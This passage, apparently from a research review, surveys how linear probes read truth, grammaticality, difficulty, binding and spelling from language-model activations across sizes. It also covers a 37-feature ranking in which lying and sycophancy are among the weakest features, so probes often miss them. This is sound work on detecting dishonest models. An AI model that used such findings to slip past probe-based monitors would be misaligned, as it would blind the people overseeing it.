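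The square root in the label law is less well supported than the size law. It comes from Qwen2.5, where the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models both need about twice as many labels as the law implies. When Wu and Wei let the exponent on N vary instead of fixing it at ½, the exponent for truth ranged from 0.11 in Ministral-3 to 0.64 in Qwen3.5. All of the exponents are positive, so larger models need fewer labels in every family, but the size of the reduction varies between families.

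### Differences between models of the same size

At 8 billion parameters, a truth probe needs about 1,200 labels to reach its halfway point in Qwen2.5, 1,000 in OLMo-3, 510 in Ministral-3, 440 in Gemma-4 and 140 in Qwen3.5. By the label law, a Qwen2.5 model would have to be about 70 times larger to need as few labels as Qwen3.5 does at this size. Probes do worse on the older Qwen1.5 models than on any other family at similar sizes, with errors from 0.14 to 0.29 for the last-token probe. Newer models are therefore often easier to read without being larger, although these comparisons do not separate the effects of better data, longer training and changes in architecture.

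Training also has a large effect. Wu and Wei probed OLMo-3 at intermediate points in its pretraining, using the last-token probe and a million labels. The error for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and then to 0.105 at the end of the second. This nearly matched the 32-billion-parameter model's error of 0.103 at the end of the first stage.

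For truth, the trend also holds in models trained further on conversations and preferences, which are the ones developers usually deploy. With 100,000 labels, the chat versions of the seven Qwen2.5 sizes had between 0.60 and 0.87 times the error of the base versions, and their error fell slightly faster with size, with an exponent of 0.30 against 0.27. The laws fitted to base models overestimated the error of the chat versions in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. In OLMo-3, the whole improvement was present after the first round of fine-tuning on example answers. Part of the improvement may be an artefact, because the probe reads a token from the chat format, which chat models handle better than base models do. Two post-trained Qwen models with 27 billion parameters showed no gain, with errors about 0.005 above the trend for Qwen3.5 base models.

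*Mixture-of-experts* models complicate the meaning of size because they use only some of their parameters for each token. One Qwen3.5 model has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. Its truth error is 0.044, while the trend for ordinary Qwen3.5 models gives 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion. Truth is therefore about as readable in this model as in an ordinary one with 13 billion parameters.

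### Grammaticality

Grammaticality is a good test of abstraction because sentences can be ungrammatical in many unrelated ways. Li and Kim fitted mass-mean probes to sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested the probes on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 datasets that each target one kind of grammatical error in English. One BLiMP sentence pair is "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump".

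The paper's main measure is the share of datasets on which a probe succeeds, meaning that it beats its shuffled-label controls by the required margin of five points. Probes succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets for Pythia-14M, the smallest model, and on 63 for Qwen3-14B, the largest. For every model except Pythia-14M, they succeeded on at least 27. The required margin is small, so a probe can succeed without being very accurate. In five of the strongest models, successful probes on English averaged about 67% accuracy, though a more flexible probe at a better layer would probably do better.

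For each pair of sentences, Li and Kim also checked whether the probe gave the grammatical one a higher score and whether the model gave it a higher probability. In small models, the probabilities were more accurate than the probe, by up to 13.4 points. The gap closed as models grew, and in some larger models the probe was more accurate, by up to 6.9 points. The correlation between the probe's advantage and the logarithm of model size was 0.79. As models grow, then, probes get better at reading grammaticality from the activations faster than the model's probabilities get better at reflecting it.

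Much of their work went into ruling out other explanations:

- **Similar sentences.** They fitted a probe to one dataset and tested it on the others, using 40 of the BLiMP datasets. At the final token, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 94% of the combinations and Pythia-14M on 8%. Leaving out combinations that involved the same type of rule lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points on average.
- **Probability.** Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable. To break the link, they trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 points in any model.
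- **Plausibility.** Probes trained on sentences that make sense were on average only 1.1 points less accurate on nonsensical ones, and 90% of the probes that had succeeded before still did.
- **Other qualities of a sentence.** Grammaticality probes sometimes picked up properties such as truth or how easy a scene is to picture. They succeeded on 11% of those datasets, compared with 56% of the combinations of grammatical datasets.

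To control for other properties, the researchers also removed from the grammaticality direction whatever it shared with the directions for those properties. The probes' performance barely changed. It collapsed when they removed what the direction shared with other grammaticality probes, as expected if those probes had found a common direction. Controlling for probability and other properties reduced performance most in the smallest models, so probes in those models rely more on properties that merely correlate with grammaticality.

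The link with size is weaker evidence than the controls, because the 25 models come from five families. The smallest all belong to the 2023 Pythia family, while the best are Llama and Qwen models that had far more training. In the test across datasets, size accounted for 59% of the variation in success at the final token, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat every larger model. Newer data probably explains part of the apparent effect of size.

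### Place, time and difficulty

In an earlier study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to read place and time from Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. According to Wu and Wei's summary, the probes read both better in the larger models. Three model sizes can show the direction of the trend but little about its shape.

Difficulty is a different kind of feature because it describes how hard a problem is to solve, not what the text states. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes to predict difficulty ratings from the activations at the end of a problem. They used three sets of 500 problems each, covering contest mathematics, competitive programming, and school mathematics from GSM8K. The ratings for the first two sets were based on human results, and those for GSM8K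 on how often language models solve the problems. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, which is 1 if the probe puts every problem in the right order.

The best correlations were 0.88 for contest mathematics, 0.81 for programming and 0.58 for GSM8K, all from models of about 70 billion parameters. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a power law to the distance from a perfect correlation, with exponents of 0.045, 0.066 and 0.020. Doubling a model's size closes only about 3%, 4% and 1% of the remaining gap. These rates can't be compared directly with those for truth, because a rank correlation and an AUROC measure different things.

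The fits are also loose, with model size accounting for 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the gap for contest mathematics and 12% for GSM8K. The 60 models come from several families and include base and chat models, as well as versions specialized for mathematics and code. The researchers kept each model's best result across all layers and several token positions, which favours larger models. Their data support the claim that models encode difficulty, but only weakly support a law about how this changes with size. They attribute the poor result on GSM8K to the source of its difficulty ratings. That may be right, but the problems also differ, and school exercises may be too similar in difficulty for a probe to rank well.

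### Features that stop improving

Not every abstract feature keeps improving with size. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, studied whether a model's activations reveal, before it answers, that it is about to recall a fact correctly. They gave models sentence openings such as "The director of the movie Inception is", covering films, songs, cities and football players. If the words of the right answer were mostly among the model's 500 likeliest next tokens, they labelled the fact "known". If those words were mostly among the least likely 30% of the vocabulary, they labelled it "forgotten". A linear probe then had to predict the label from the last token of the opening. Four of their models come from the Pythia family, whose members had the same training data:

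| Pythia model | AUROC | Probe accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.551 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.000 |
| 1.4B | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.028 |
| 6.9B | 0.857 | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.081 |
| 12B | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.120 |

The steady improvement with size that Tamoyan and colleagues describe in the last column comes from a falling baseline, not from higher probe accuracy. The baseline reflects the share of the more common label, and it falls because larger models know more of the facts, which makes the two labels more evenly balanced. AUROC, which does not depend on that balance, is flat from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters. In the Gemma-2 family it barely changes, from 0.896 at 2 billion parameters to 0.903 at 9 billion. The feature appears somewhere between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters and then stays about equally readable. Tamoyan and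 colleagues' conclusion is closer to this reading. They say a model needs some minimum size to encode the signal, but the signal's strength does not grow in proportion to size after that.

Each model has its own labels, so the probes are not doing exactly the same task. The 12-billion-parameter model may recall a fact that the 1.4-billion-parameter model can no longer recall. The larger model could represent more clearly which facts it can recall, and its probe could still score no higher if the facts it can and can't recall are harder to tell apart.

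A similar plateau appears when the labels are the same for every model. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, studied *binding*, which means keeping track of which item in a text goes with which. Each prompt assigns a task to each of six names, adds distracting words, and then asks for the task of one name. The pairings are randomized for each prompt, so knowing more about the world does not help. A probe at a middle layer has to identify the right task from the six, and chance accuracy is 17%.

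At the end of training, probes on Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters were at or barely above that baseline, while probes on models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters were right 65% to 71% of the time. Binding goes from almost unreadable to fairly readable between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, then changes little up to 6.9 billion. Ravulapalli and Chadha probed a fixed middle layer in each model, so they would have missed a gain at another depth.

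The models' own answers did not improve over this range either. In a related set of trials, the fully trained 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter models each gave the right task about 32% of the time, much less often than a probe could find it. When Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the activations towards the task that the probe had identified, accuracy rose to 75% in the smaller model and 60% in the larger. The models could therefore act on the binding when the intervention made it more prominent, but often failed to do so on their own.

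It is less clear how well binding probes generalize. In a separate test on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the probe was tested on prompts worded differently from those it was trained on. On the prompts that the model itself got wrong, the probe was right only 14% of the time. It may have had too little training data, with only 20 examples for each possible answer, or it may have learned a form of binding tied to one way of phrasing the question.

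A second model family, OLMo-2, also shows no steady gain. Probes ended at 2.3 times the baseline on its 1-billion-parameter model and at 1.6 times on its 13-billion-parameter model. But Ravulapalli and Chadha did not release the code behind these figures and warn that nobody can check how they chose the layers, so the apparent decline may not be real.

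## Whether abstract features gain on surface cues

Abstract features are usually easier to read in larger models, but surface cues may become easier to read by just as much. The evidence on their relative prominence is mixed. As models grow, truth becomes more prominent than some closely competing features, such as the association between a city and a country. Across a broader set of features, however, the order of prominence hardly changes with size, and language and odd spelling remain much more prominent than lying and sycophancy.

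### Truth and association in Llama-2

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested that small models represent surface characteristics of a text, while large ones linearly represent more abstract concepts, possibly including truth. Mid-sized models might represent moderately abstract concepts such as "close association", which links Beijing with China whether or not a sentence about them is true.

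Much of their evidence comes from *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The method uses no labels, so a feature shows up in the first components only if it is more prominent than most other features of those texts. It therefore gives a rough test of how prominent a feature is relative to others, which a probe's error doesn't measure.

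They applied the method to Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In one pair of datasets, each sentence compares two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. One dataset has sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and the other uses "smaller" in place of "larger".

| Llama-2 model | What the first two components separate |
|---|---|
| 7B | Sentences that contain certain words, such as "eighty", from the rest |
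| 13B | True from false, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" |
| 70B | True from false, in the same direction for both |

The opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model suggest that its most prominent feature was something that correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the other, rather than truth itself. One such feature would be whether the first number is bigger than the second, which makes a "larger" sentence true and a "smaller" sentence false.

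A second test distinguishes truth from association by comparing a dataset of statements with a dataset of their negations. "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but Paris and France are equally associated in both. A direction for association therefore separates true from false statements in opposite ways in the two datasets, while a direction for truth separates them in the same way. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions separating true from false statements in the two datasets were opposite in early layers, at right angles around layer 12, and the same in later layers. Marks and Tegmark interpret this to mean that the model computes something like association first and truth afterwards. On this view, later layers of one model differ from its early layers much as a large model differs from a small one.

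Probes also transferred better between datasets in larger models. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Marks and Tegmark added the mass-mean direction from the number comparisons to the activations for false Spanish statements. This shifted the model's true-or-false output 26% of the way to its output for true statements in the 13-billion-parameter model, and 66% of the way in the largest. With the direction from the city statements, the shift fell from 77% in the 13-billion-parameter model to 58% in the largest.

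These results come from three models in one family. Marks and Tegmark built the datasets to vary in little except truth, so few other features could have dominated the first component. Even so, when they took activations from the last word of each sentence instead of the full stop, the leading components sometimes grouped sentences by that word, such as all those ending in "China". The results support the claim that truth overtakes word identity and association in uniform text, but they don't show how truth compares with a cue such as the language of a passage.

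### How far truth directions reach

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the cities test at every layer of newer models, mainly the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative sentences were nearly perfect on other affirmative sentences. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always scored false sentences above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

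The researchers then measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along each of two directions. One separates true from false in the same way for all sentences, and the other reverses when the sentence contains "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation and the general one for about 10%. Each accounted for about 33% at layer 12, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more than the reversing one.

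Association fits the results better than *sentence polarity* (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated), which Poulis and colleagues conclude is what early layers mainly capture. The early probes sort true affirmative sentences from false ones almost perfectly, and a direction that tracked only polarity could not do that. Association would explain both this success and the reversal on negated sentences, and it is the kind of intermediate concept that Marks and Tegmark had in mind.

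Even in later layers, the direction that separates true from false statements does not fully generalize to harder tasks. One such task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82 on new ones, but a probe trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on the five-city statements. With two cities, a model can check each fact separately without counting. The difficulty began with lists of three. Similarly, probes trained on equations with two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three. Generalization failed at about the same point in all four models, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters. That range is too narrow to show whether much larger models overcome the limit.

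Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, did test a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 chat model. Their datasets covered truth by definition, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. The same probes were close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lying:

- **Sycophantic lying.** The model gives up its own answer to an exam question in favour of one that a user with expert credentials prefers.
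- **Expectation-inverted lying.** The prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against what the user expects and counts as the lie.

A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth. This is below chance, as expected if the probe had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

Plain statements of fact make an ambiguous training set, because literal truth and honesty towards the user predict the same labels. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets together, it did well on all of them, so there is a direction that works for every kind of data, but training on one kind does not find it.

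Model size made little difference to this failure. In base models, probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.59 and 0.62. Post-training changed the relation between factual truth and sycophancy much more than a ninefold increase in size did. The drop is less certain in the Qwen models, where it appeared only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more strongly.

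### Surface cues at different depths

Abstract features could also gain on surface cues because the surface cues fade. Surface cues do fade in the middle layers, but in small models as well as large ones.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues studied five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the *intrinsic dimension* of the activations at each layer, roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to describe them. The intrinsic dimension rose to a peak, usually in the first half of the model. Around this peak, probes became worse at recovering a sentence's length and the words it contains, but came close to their best at detecting scrambled word order, words that make no sense in context, and clauses in an implausible order. Information about specific words partly returned in later layers,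 perhaps because the model has to output words.

A smaller and a larger Pythia model showed the same pattern. Among the five main models, those that predicted text better reached the peak earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This supports a link between abstraction and model quality, but it isn't evidence of a link to parameter count, because the five models are about the same size. The correlation is based on only 15 points, one for each model on each of three text collections.

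Li and Subramani (2025) compared more sizes in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, using 25 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used linear probes to identify a word's *lemma*, or dictionary form, and its *inflection*, such as past tense or plural. "Walk" and "walked" share a lemma, while "walked" and "jumped" share an inflection. Accuracy on the lemma was 80% to 100% in the first layers and then declined with depth, in one model from 90% to 30%. Accuracy on inflection stayed between 90% and 100% at nearly every layer. Both patterns held from the smallest models to the largest.

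The lemma result is the weaker of the two. There are thousands of lemmas, and probes did about as well when Li and Subramani assigned each word a random label, so the probes may have memorized words. But the contrast between the two properties suggests that grammatical information gains on word identity across the layers of each model, in small models as well as large ones.

### Spelling

Spelling is a useful test case because a language model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to learn which letters each token contains. In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) trained probes to detect whether a token contains a given letter, using only the token's *embedding* (the vector the model assigns to it before the first layer). The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed letters and false alarms and is about 50 at chance, was 94 for GPT-J,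 their largest model, 84 for GPT-2, and 77 to 79 for two versions of BERT. This surface cue therefore appeared easier to detect in larger models, although the models also differed in training data and in how they split text into tokens.

Those probes were small neural networks, so their scores are weak evidence about linear accessibility. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) also used a nonlinear probe, because a linear classifier could not extract characters from the embeddings they studied.

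Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, had more success with linear probes in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model a neutral sentence about a word, such as one stating that "cat" appears in it, and probed the word's own tokens. In every model, the probes identified the word's first, last and most frequent letter better than crude predictors such as word length did. About 70% of this signal was already in the embedding. Some of it may come from recognizing familiar tokens, because a new word can end in a token that also occurs in the training words. That could explain part of the disagreement with Hiraoka and Inui.

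The signal did not grow reliably with model size. Its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count was 0.47 for the last letter, which is not statistically significant, and slightly negative for the other two. The last-letter correlation was 0.73 when Acharya and colleagues asked the model for that letter and probed the position where the answer was due. All of that growth with size came from later layers. In the smallest model, probes at the answer position beat the crude predictors by 26 points, compared with 31 for probes on the word's own tokens. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, the margin was 43 points at the answer position and 34 on the word's tokens.

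About 70% of the gain from asking depended on asking for the last letter specifically. Asking about another property of the spelling added almost nothing. So a surface cue can also become more accessible as models grow, at least when the prompt is about that cue. Within a single model, the relative accessibility of two features depends on the layer, the token and the prompt.

### Ranking 37 features

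In August 2026, the researchers who ran the test with Spanish code and English prose compared 37 features directly. Some were surface cues, such as capital letters, a planted word or a particular emoji. Others concerned style, such as formality and hedging; structure, such as whether a passage argues for a thesis; or content, such as lying, harmful advice and sycophancy.

For each pair of features, the researchers built an ambiguous training set. They had one language model write passages on shared topics with every combination of the two features, and had a second model check them. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 were workable. The researchers trained on each of these in both orientations, such as Spanish code against English prose and English code against Spanish prose, for 1,326 comparisons. Most of the work used Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

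They trained three classifiers on each set. The first was a fine-tuned copy of the whole model, which read the passage and answered X or Y. The second was a linear probe on the activations averaged over the passage. The third was a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. They then tested the classifiers on conflict cases.

A classifier's *log-odds* for an answer are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other answer. They are measured in nats, and 3 nats is about 20 to 1. For features A and B, let d(A, B) be the average log-odds, over both kinds of conflict case, for the answer that A predicts. It is positive if the classifier follows A and negative if it follows B. The researchers gave each feature a *strength*, s, chosen by least squares so that across all pairs

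d(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

This works like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. Only differences matter, so adding the same number to every strength doesn't change the predictions.

A single strength value per feature was enough to predict most results. When the researchers left out one pair of features, refitted the strengths and predicted which feature the classifier would follow, they were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The ranking was also consistent, since a classifier that followed A over B and B over C followed A over C in more than 98% of cases.

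Language and leetspeak, which affect a whole passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and the writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one comparison, the training data paired emotional tone with lying and flat tone with accuracy. The test passage was flat in tone, but every sentence in it was false, including a claim that underground clockwork engines cause the tides. The classifier grouped it with the flat, accurate passages by a margin of 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1.

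Relative strength also varied with depth. In probes, language was strong in the first and last layers and much weaker in the middle, while argumentative structure showed the opposite pattern. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that the middle layers favour abstract features. Yet lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features at every depth, so an abstraction phase does not strengthen all abstract features equally.

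### Why a probe follows the larger activation difference

For probes, strength depended almost entirely on the length of the activation difference. A short derivation explains why. Suppose the average activation of a passage is a baseline *m* plus or minus half a vector for each feature, **a** for A and **b** for B. The two training classes, with both features present or both absent, have the means *m* + (**a** + **b**)/2 and *m* − (**a** + **b**)/2. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between them, **a** + **b**, as its weights. A conflict case with A but not B has the mean *m* + (**a** − **b**)/2, so its score relative to the midpoint is

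(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**)/2 = (|**a**|² − |**b**|²)/2

The cross terms cancel, so the overlap between the two features does not affect the score. The score is positive if **a** is longer and negative if **b** is longer, so the probe follows whichever feature has the larger activation difference.

The earlier example of Spanish and code gives the same answer. The Spanish vector, (4, 0), has a squared length of 16, and the code vector, (1, 2), has a squared length of 5. Half the difference is 5.5, which is how far Spanish prose scored above the threshold (20 versus 14.5).

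The derivation is exact for mass-mean probes and approximate for the heavily regularized logistic regression that the researchers used. It also assumes that the effects of the two features add up. Real activations depart from this assumption, but the prediction still holds for most pairs.

### What changes with model size

The researchers repeated 100 of the pairs, covering all 37 features, on four larger models to see whether the ranking depends on the model.

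| Model compared with Qwen3-1.7B | Model family | Rank correlation, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Same | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | Same | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Different | 0.86 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Different | 0.87 |

For probes, the rank correlation was 0.98 or 0.99 with each of these models, including Qwen3-32B, which is 19 times larger than Qwen3-1.7B. In a list of 37 features, a rank correlation of 0.98 means that features typically move by about two places, compared with about six at 0.82.

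The probe result is strong evidence against a general shift from surface to abstract features over this range of sizes. Random error would lower a correlation, so a value this high is unlikely to be due to chance. The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret. The correlation falls from 0.92 to 0.82 between the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, which could mean that size changes which features fine-tuning favors. But switching to an 8-billion-parameter model from another family lowers it almost as much, the confidence intervals are wide, and a correlation does not show which features moved up.

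A separate test compared Qwen3.6-27B with Qwen3-1.7B. With fine-tuning, all the safety-relevant features were stronger in the larger model, though most were still among the weakest features. The gain was large for harmfulness and smaller for the others, and gains were generally weaker with probes. Qwen3.6-27B is also from a newer generation, so better training data or methods could account for some of the gain.

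### Where fine-tuning departs from the probe

Fine-tuning and probing gave related but different rankings of the 37 features. Their rank correlation was 0.63 when the probe used activations averaged over the passage and 0.85 when it used the last token of the prompt. They disagreed most on planted words and other fixed marks, which fine-tuning picked up much more readily than their activation differences would suggest. A mark that occurs once barely changes the average over a passage, but the model can attend to it when it answers, which may explain the disagreement.

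Instructions also affect which feature a model follows after fine-tuning. When the prompt named a feature and told the model to ignore everything else, the fine-tuned model usually moved towards that feature, even in most cases where it had been following the other one. But it followed some of the strongest features less when they were named. In Qwen3.6-27B, naming a feature worked even for lying. The probe averaged over the passage hardly changed, although its passages came after the same instruction. So the prompt changed how the model used its representation of the passage more than it changed the representation itself, much as Acharya and colleagues found for spelling.

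Making the weaker feature more extreme, such as by turning every sentence into an absurd lie, moved fine-tuned models towards it by 3.7 nats on average and probes by 0.22 nats. Clear results often have margins of 5 to 20 nats, so this change flipped only close ones. Adding conflict cases to the training data was more effective. When the researchers added one of the two kinds of conflict case, labelled by the weaker feature, the classifier got the other kind right for 69% of pairs. It failed consistently when the gap in strength was more than about 12.7 nats, mostly on features such as lying.

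The strength of a feature only partly explains whether a model learns it during fine-tuning. When two features were almost equally strong, about 40% of the fine-tuned models followed neither and gave the same answer to nearly every passage. How the features were paired in the training data sometimes mattered too. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, while one trained to distinguish confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. The researchers could not find a rule that predicts such cases.

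In earlier tests on 21 of the features, the same ranking predicted what models learned from preference training and which behaviours they picked up when trained to write differently for the two classes. But when the researchers extended the design from two features to six, the probe and fine-tuning results no longer fully agreed.

A person designed the study's experiments, but AI agents ran most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The greatest concern is the generated passages, which the author only spot-checked. If the model that wrote them expressed lying or sycophancy in a muted or inconsistent way, those features would look weaker than they are. This would distort the ranking in the same way for every model, so the high correlations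 between models do not rule it out.

### Lower error with the same ranking

The steady fall in probe error that Wu and Wei found is compatible with a stable ranking. If all activation differences grow by the same factor, as in the two-dimensional example, each feature becomes easier to distinguish from the variation between individual texts, but the order of the features stays the same.

Suppose the texts in each class scatter around their mean in a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. If the means are a distance L apart, the error of a mass-mean probe is Φ(−L/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let every activation difference double relative to the scatter as the model grows:

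| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| L/σ for truth | 1 | 2 |
| Probe error for truth | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| L/σ for language | 4 | 8 |
| Probe error for language | 0.002 | almost 0 |
| Score in favour of language in a conflict case, in units of σ² | 7.5 | 30 |

The error for truth falls by two-thirds, but a probe trained on ambiguous data follows language in both models. Even if truth gained on language, the probe could still follow language. For example, if L/σ tripled from 1 to 3 for truth and doubled from 4 to 8 for language, it would still be much larger for language.

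In Wu and Wei's results for Qwen2.5, the error on truth fell from 0.18 to 0.056 as models grew 147-fold. By the formula above, that drop requires L/σ to grow by a factor of only about 1.7. A surface cue that started with twice the activation difference of truth would keep its lead even if its own difference did not grow. This is only a rough illustration, because Wu and Wei's probe read every layer and was not a mass-mean probe.

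Different probes also favour different features. Wu and Wei trained their probe on minimal pairs, which remove most surface cues, and applied it to the last token, where the model could have summarised the whole statement. Averaging over a passage favours features that affect every word, such as language, over those that show up in only a few tokens, such as a false claim. Some of the gap between language and lying may come from this averaging.

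Marks and Tegmark's results are also consistent with this. Their sentences shared a template and a topic, so truth only had to be more prominent than word identity and association to become the most prominent feature. In a larger model, it could be that and still be far less prominent than the language of the passage.

A rank correlation ignores the distance between features, so it can also miss a gain that matters in practice. If language led lying by 15 nats in a small model and 10 in a large one, their order would be the same. But adding one kind of conflict case stopped working at a gap of 12.7 nats, so this correction to the training data might succeed in the large model and fail in the small one.

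## Why scale would change what is linearly accessible

As models grow, probe error on abstract features falls roughly as a power law, but the order in which features stand out hardly changes. An explanation has to account for both results. Wider models have more room to keep features apart, which could make all features easier to read. Training gives more space to common and simple features, which could keep the order stable. Deeper models can also compute more before a probe reads the result, which would favour abstract features over surface cues and so change the order.

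### More features than dimensions

A layer with 4,096 activations has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and text has far more properties than that. *Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This can work because any one passage has only a few of the features.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three features in a plane. The directions for A, B and C each have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. If each feature's direction also serves as its probe, the scores are:

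| Features present | Probe for A | Probe for B | Probe for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| A and B | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of ¼ classifies every feature correctly when one or two are present, though the margin is smaller with two. When all three are present, their vectors cancel, so no decoder can distinguish the text from one with none of the features. A third dimension would fix this because the directions could be at right angles, making every score exactly 0 or 1.

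The same trade-off applies to any number of features. Shi and colleagues review a classical bound showing that, in a layer of width d, the squared overlap between two feature directions averages at least about 1/d when features far outnumber dimensions. The typical (root-mean-square) overlap is therefore at least about 0.033 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 896 activations per token, and 0.011 in the largest, which has 8,192. The number of features barely affects this minimum, so a larger model can store many more features and still have less interference.

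If interference were the only source of scatter, and models kept it close to the minimum, every activation difference would triple relative to the scatter from the smallest model to the largest. The earlier rough calculation showed that an increase of only about 1.7 times is needed to account for the fall in the error on truth. A drop in interference could therefore explain the whole trend, although some of the scatter surely has other causes.

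### The width that linear reading requires

Garg and colleagues worked out how wide a layer must be for linear probes to read every feature. Suppose there are m features in all, a text has at most k of them, and each probe's score may be wrong by at most ε. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, the other features in a text can add at most kμ to a probe's score, so μ has to be about ε/k. Random directions overlap this little once the width is about (log m)/μ², up to a constant. Substituting for μ gives

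d ≈ k² log m / ε²

Garg and colleagues also proved that no other choice of directions and linear probes can do much better, because the width must be at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k). With a nonlinear decoder, a width of about k log(m/k) is enough. Making features linearly accessible therefore requires more width than just representing them linearly.

The width a layer needs grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, so a layer can hold a number of features that is exponential in its width. The number that can be present at once is more tightly limited. Doubling the width lets linear probes handle about 1.4 times as many simultaneous features, whereas a nonlinear decoder could handle about twice as many. Extra width should therefore help linear probes most on texts that express many features at once.

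These bounds guarantee a correct reading for every possible combination of features. In a typical text, some overlaps raise a probe's score and others lower it. If their signs are random, the total interference grows with √k instead of k, and a width proportional to k is enough. An AUROC is an average over texts, so the quadratic bound probably overstates how much interference limits an ordinary probing experiment.

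The choice of score also matters, because predicting a feature's exact value is much harder for a linear probe than ranking texts by it. In another example, Shi and colleagues store two rare features in a single dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. The best linear probe for either feature explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are, while a simple nonlinear decoder becomes almost perfect as they get rarer. But if each feature independently occurs in 1% of texts, the same linear probe has an AUROC of 0.995, because it confuses only texts that have both features with texts that have neither.

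### Which features gain from extra room

Extra width should help rare features most. In the toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the most frequent features have directions almost at right angles to the rest, while less important ones overlap more. The model's loss is mainly a weighted sum of the squared overlaps, so extra width can improve the frequent features only slightly.

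Rarity and abstractness are different properties, however. A particular emoji is a rare surface cue, while truth is an abstract feature that applies to almost every factual statement. The capacity explanation therefore gives no reason to expect truth to become more linearly accessible relative to the emoji as models grow.

Less interference would not change the ranking either, because a mass-mean probe follows the longer activation difference however much the two features overlap. The exception is a feature that a small model had no room to represent, which would enter the ranking only in a larger model.

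Evidence from single neurons is mixed. Researchers trained *sparse probes*, linear probes limited to one or a few neurons, to find more than 100 features in ten categories across seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, features were concentrated in fewer neurons in larger models, as one might expect if larger models had more room for features. But while some features gained a neuron of their own in larger models, others split into finer features, and many stayed the same or appeared with no clear relation to model size.

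These results are also only indirect evidence about interference. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features each have their own neuron and the whole representation is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions remain at right angles. The rotation would make a sparse probe less accurate but would not affect an ordinary linear probe. A feature concentrated in fewer neurons is therefore not necessarily more linearly accessible.

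### Emotions spread over more directions

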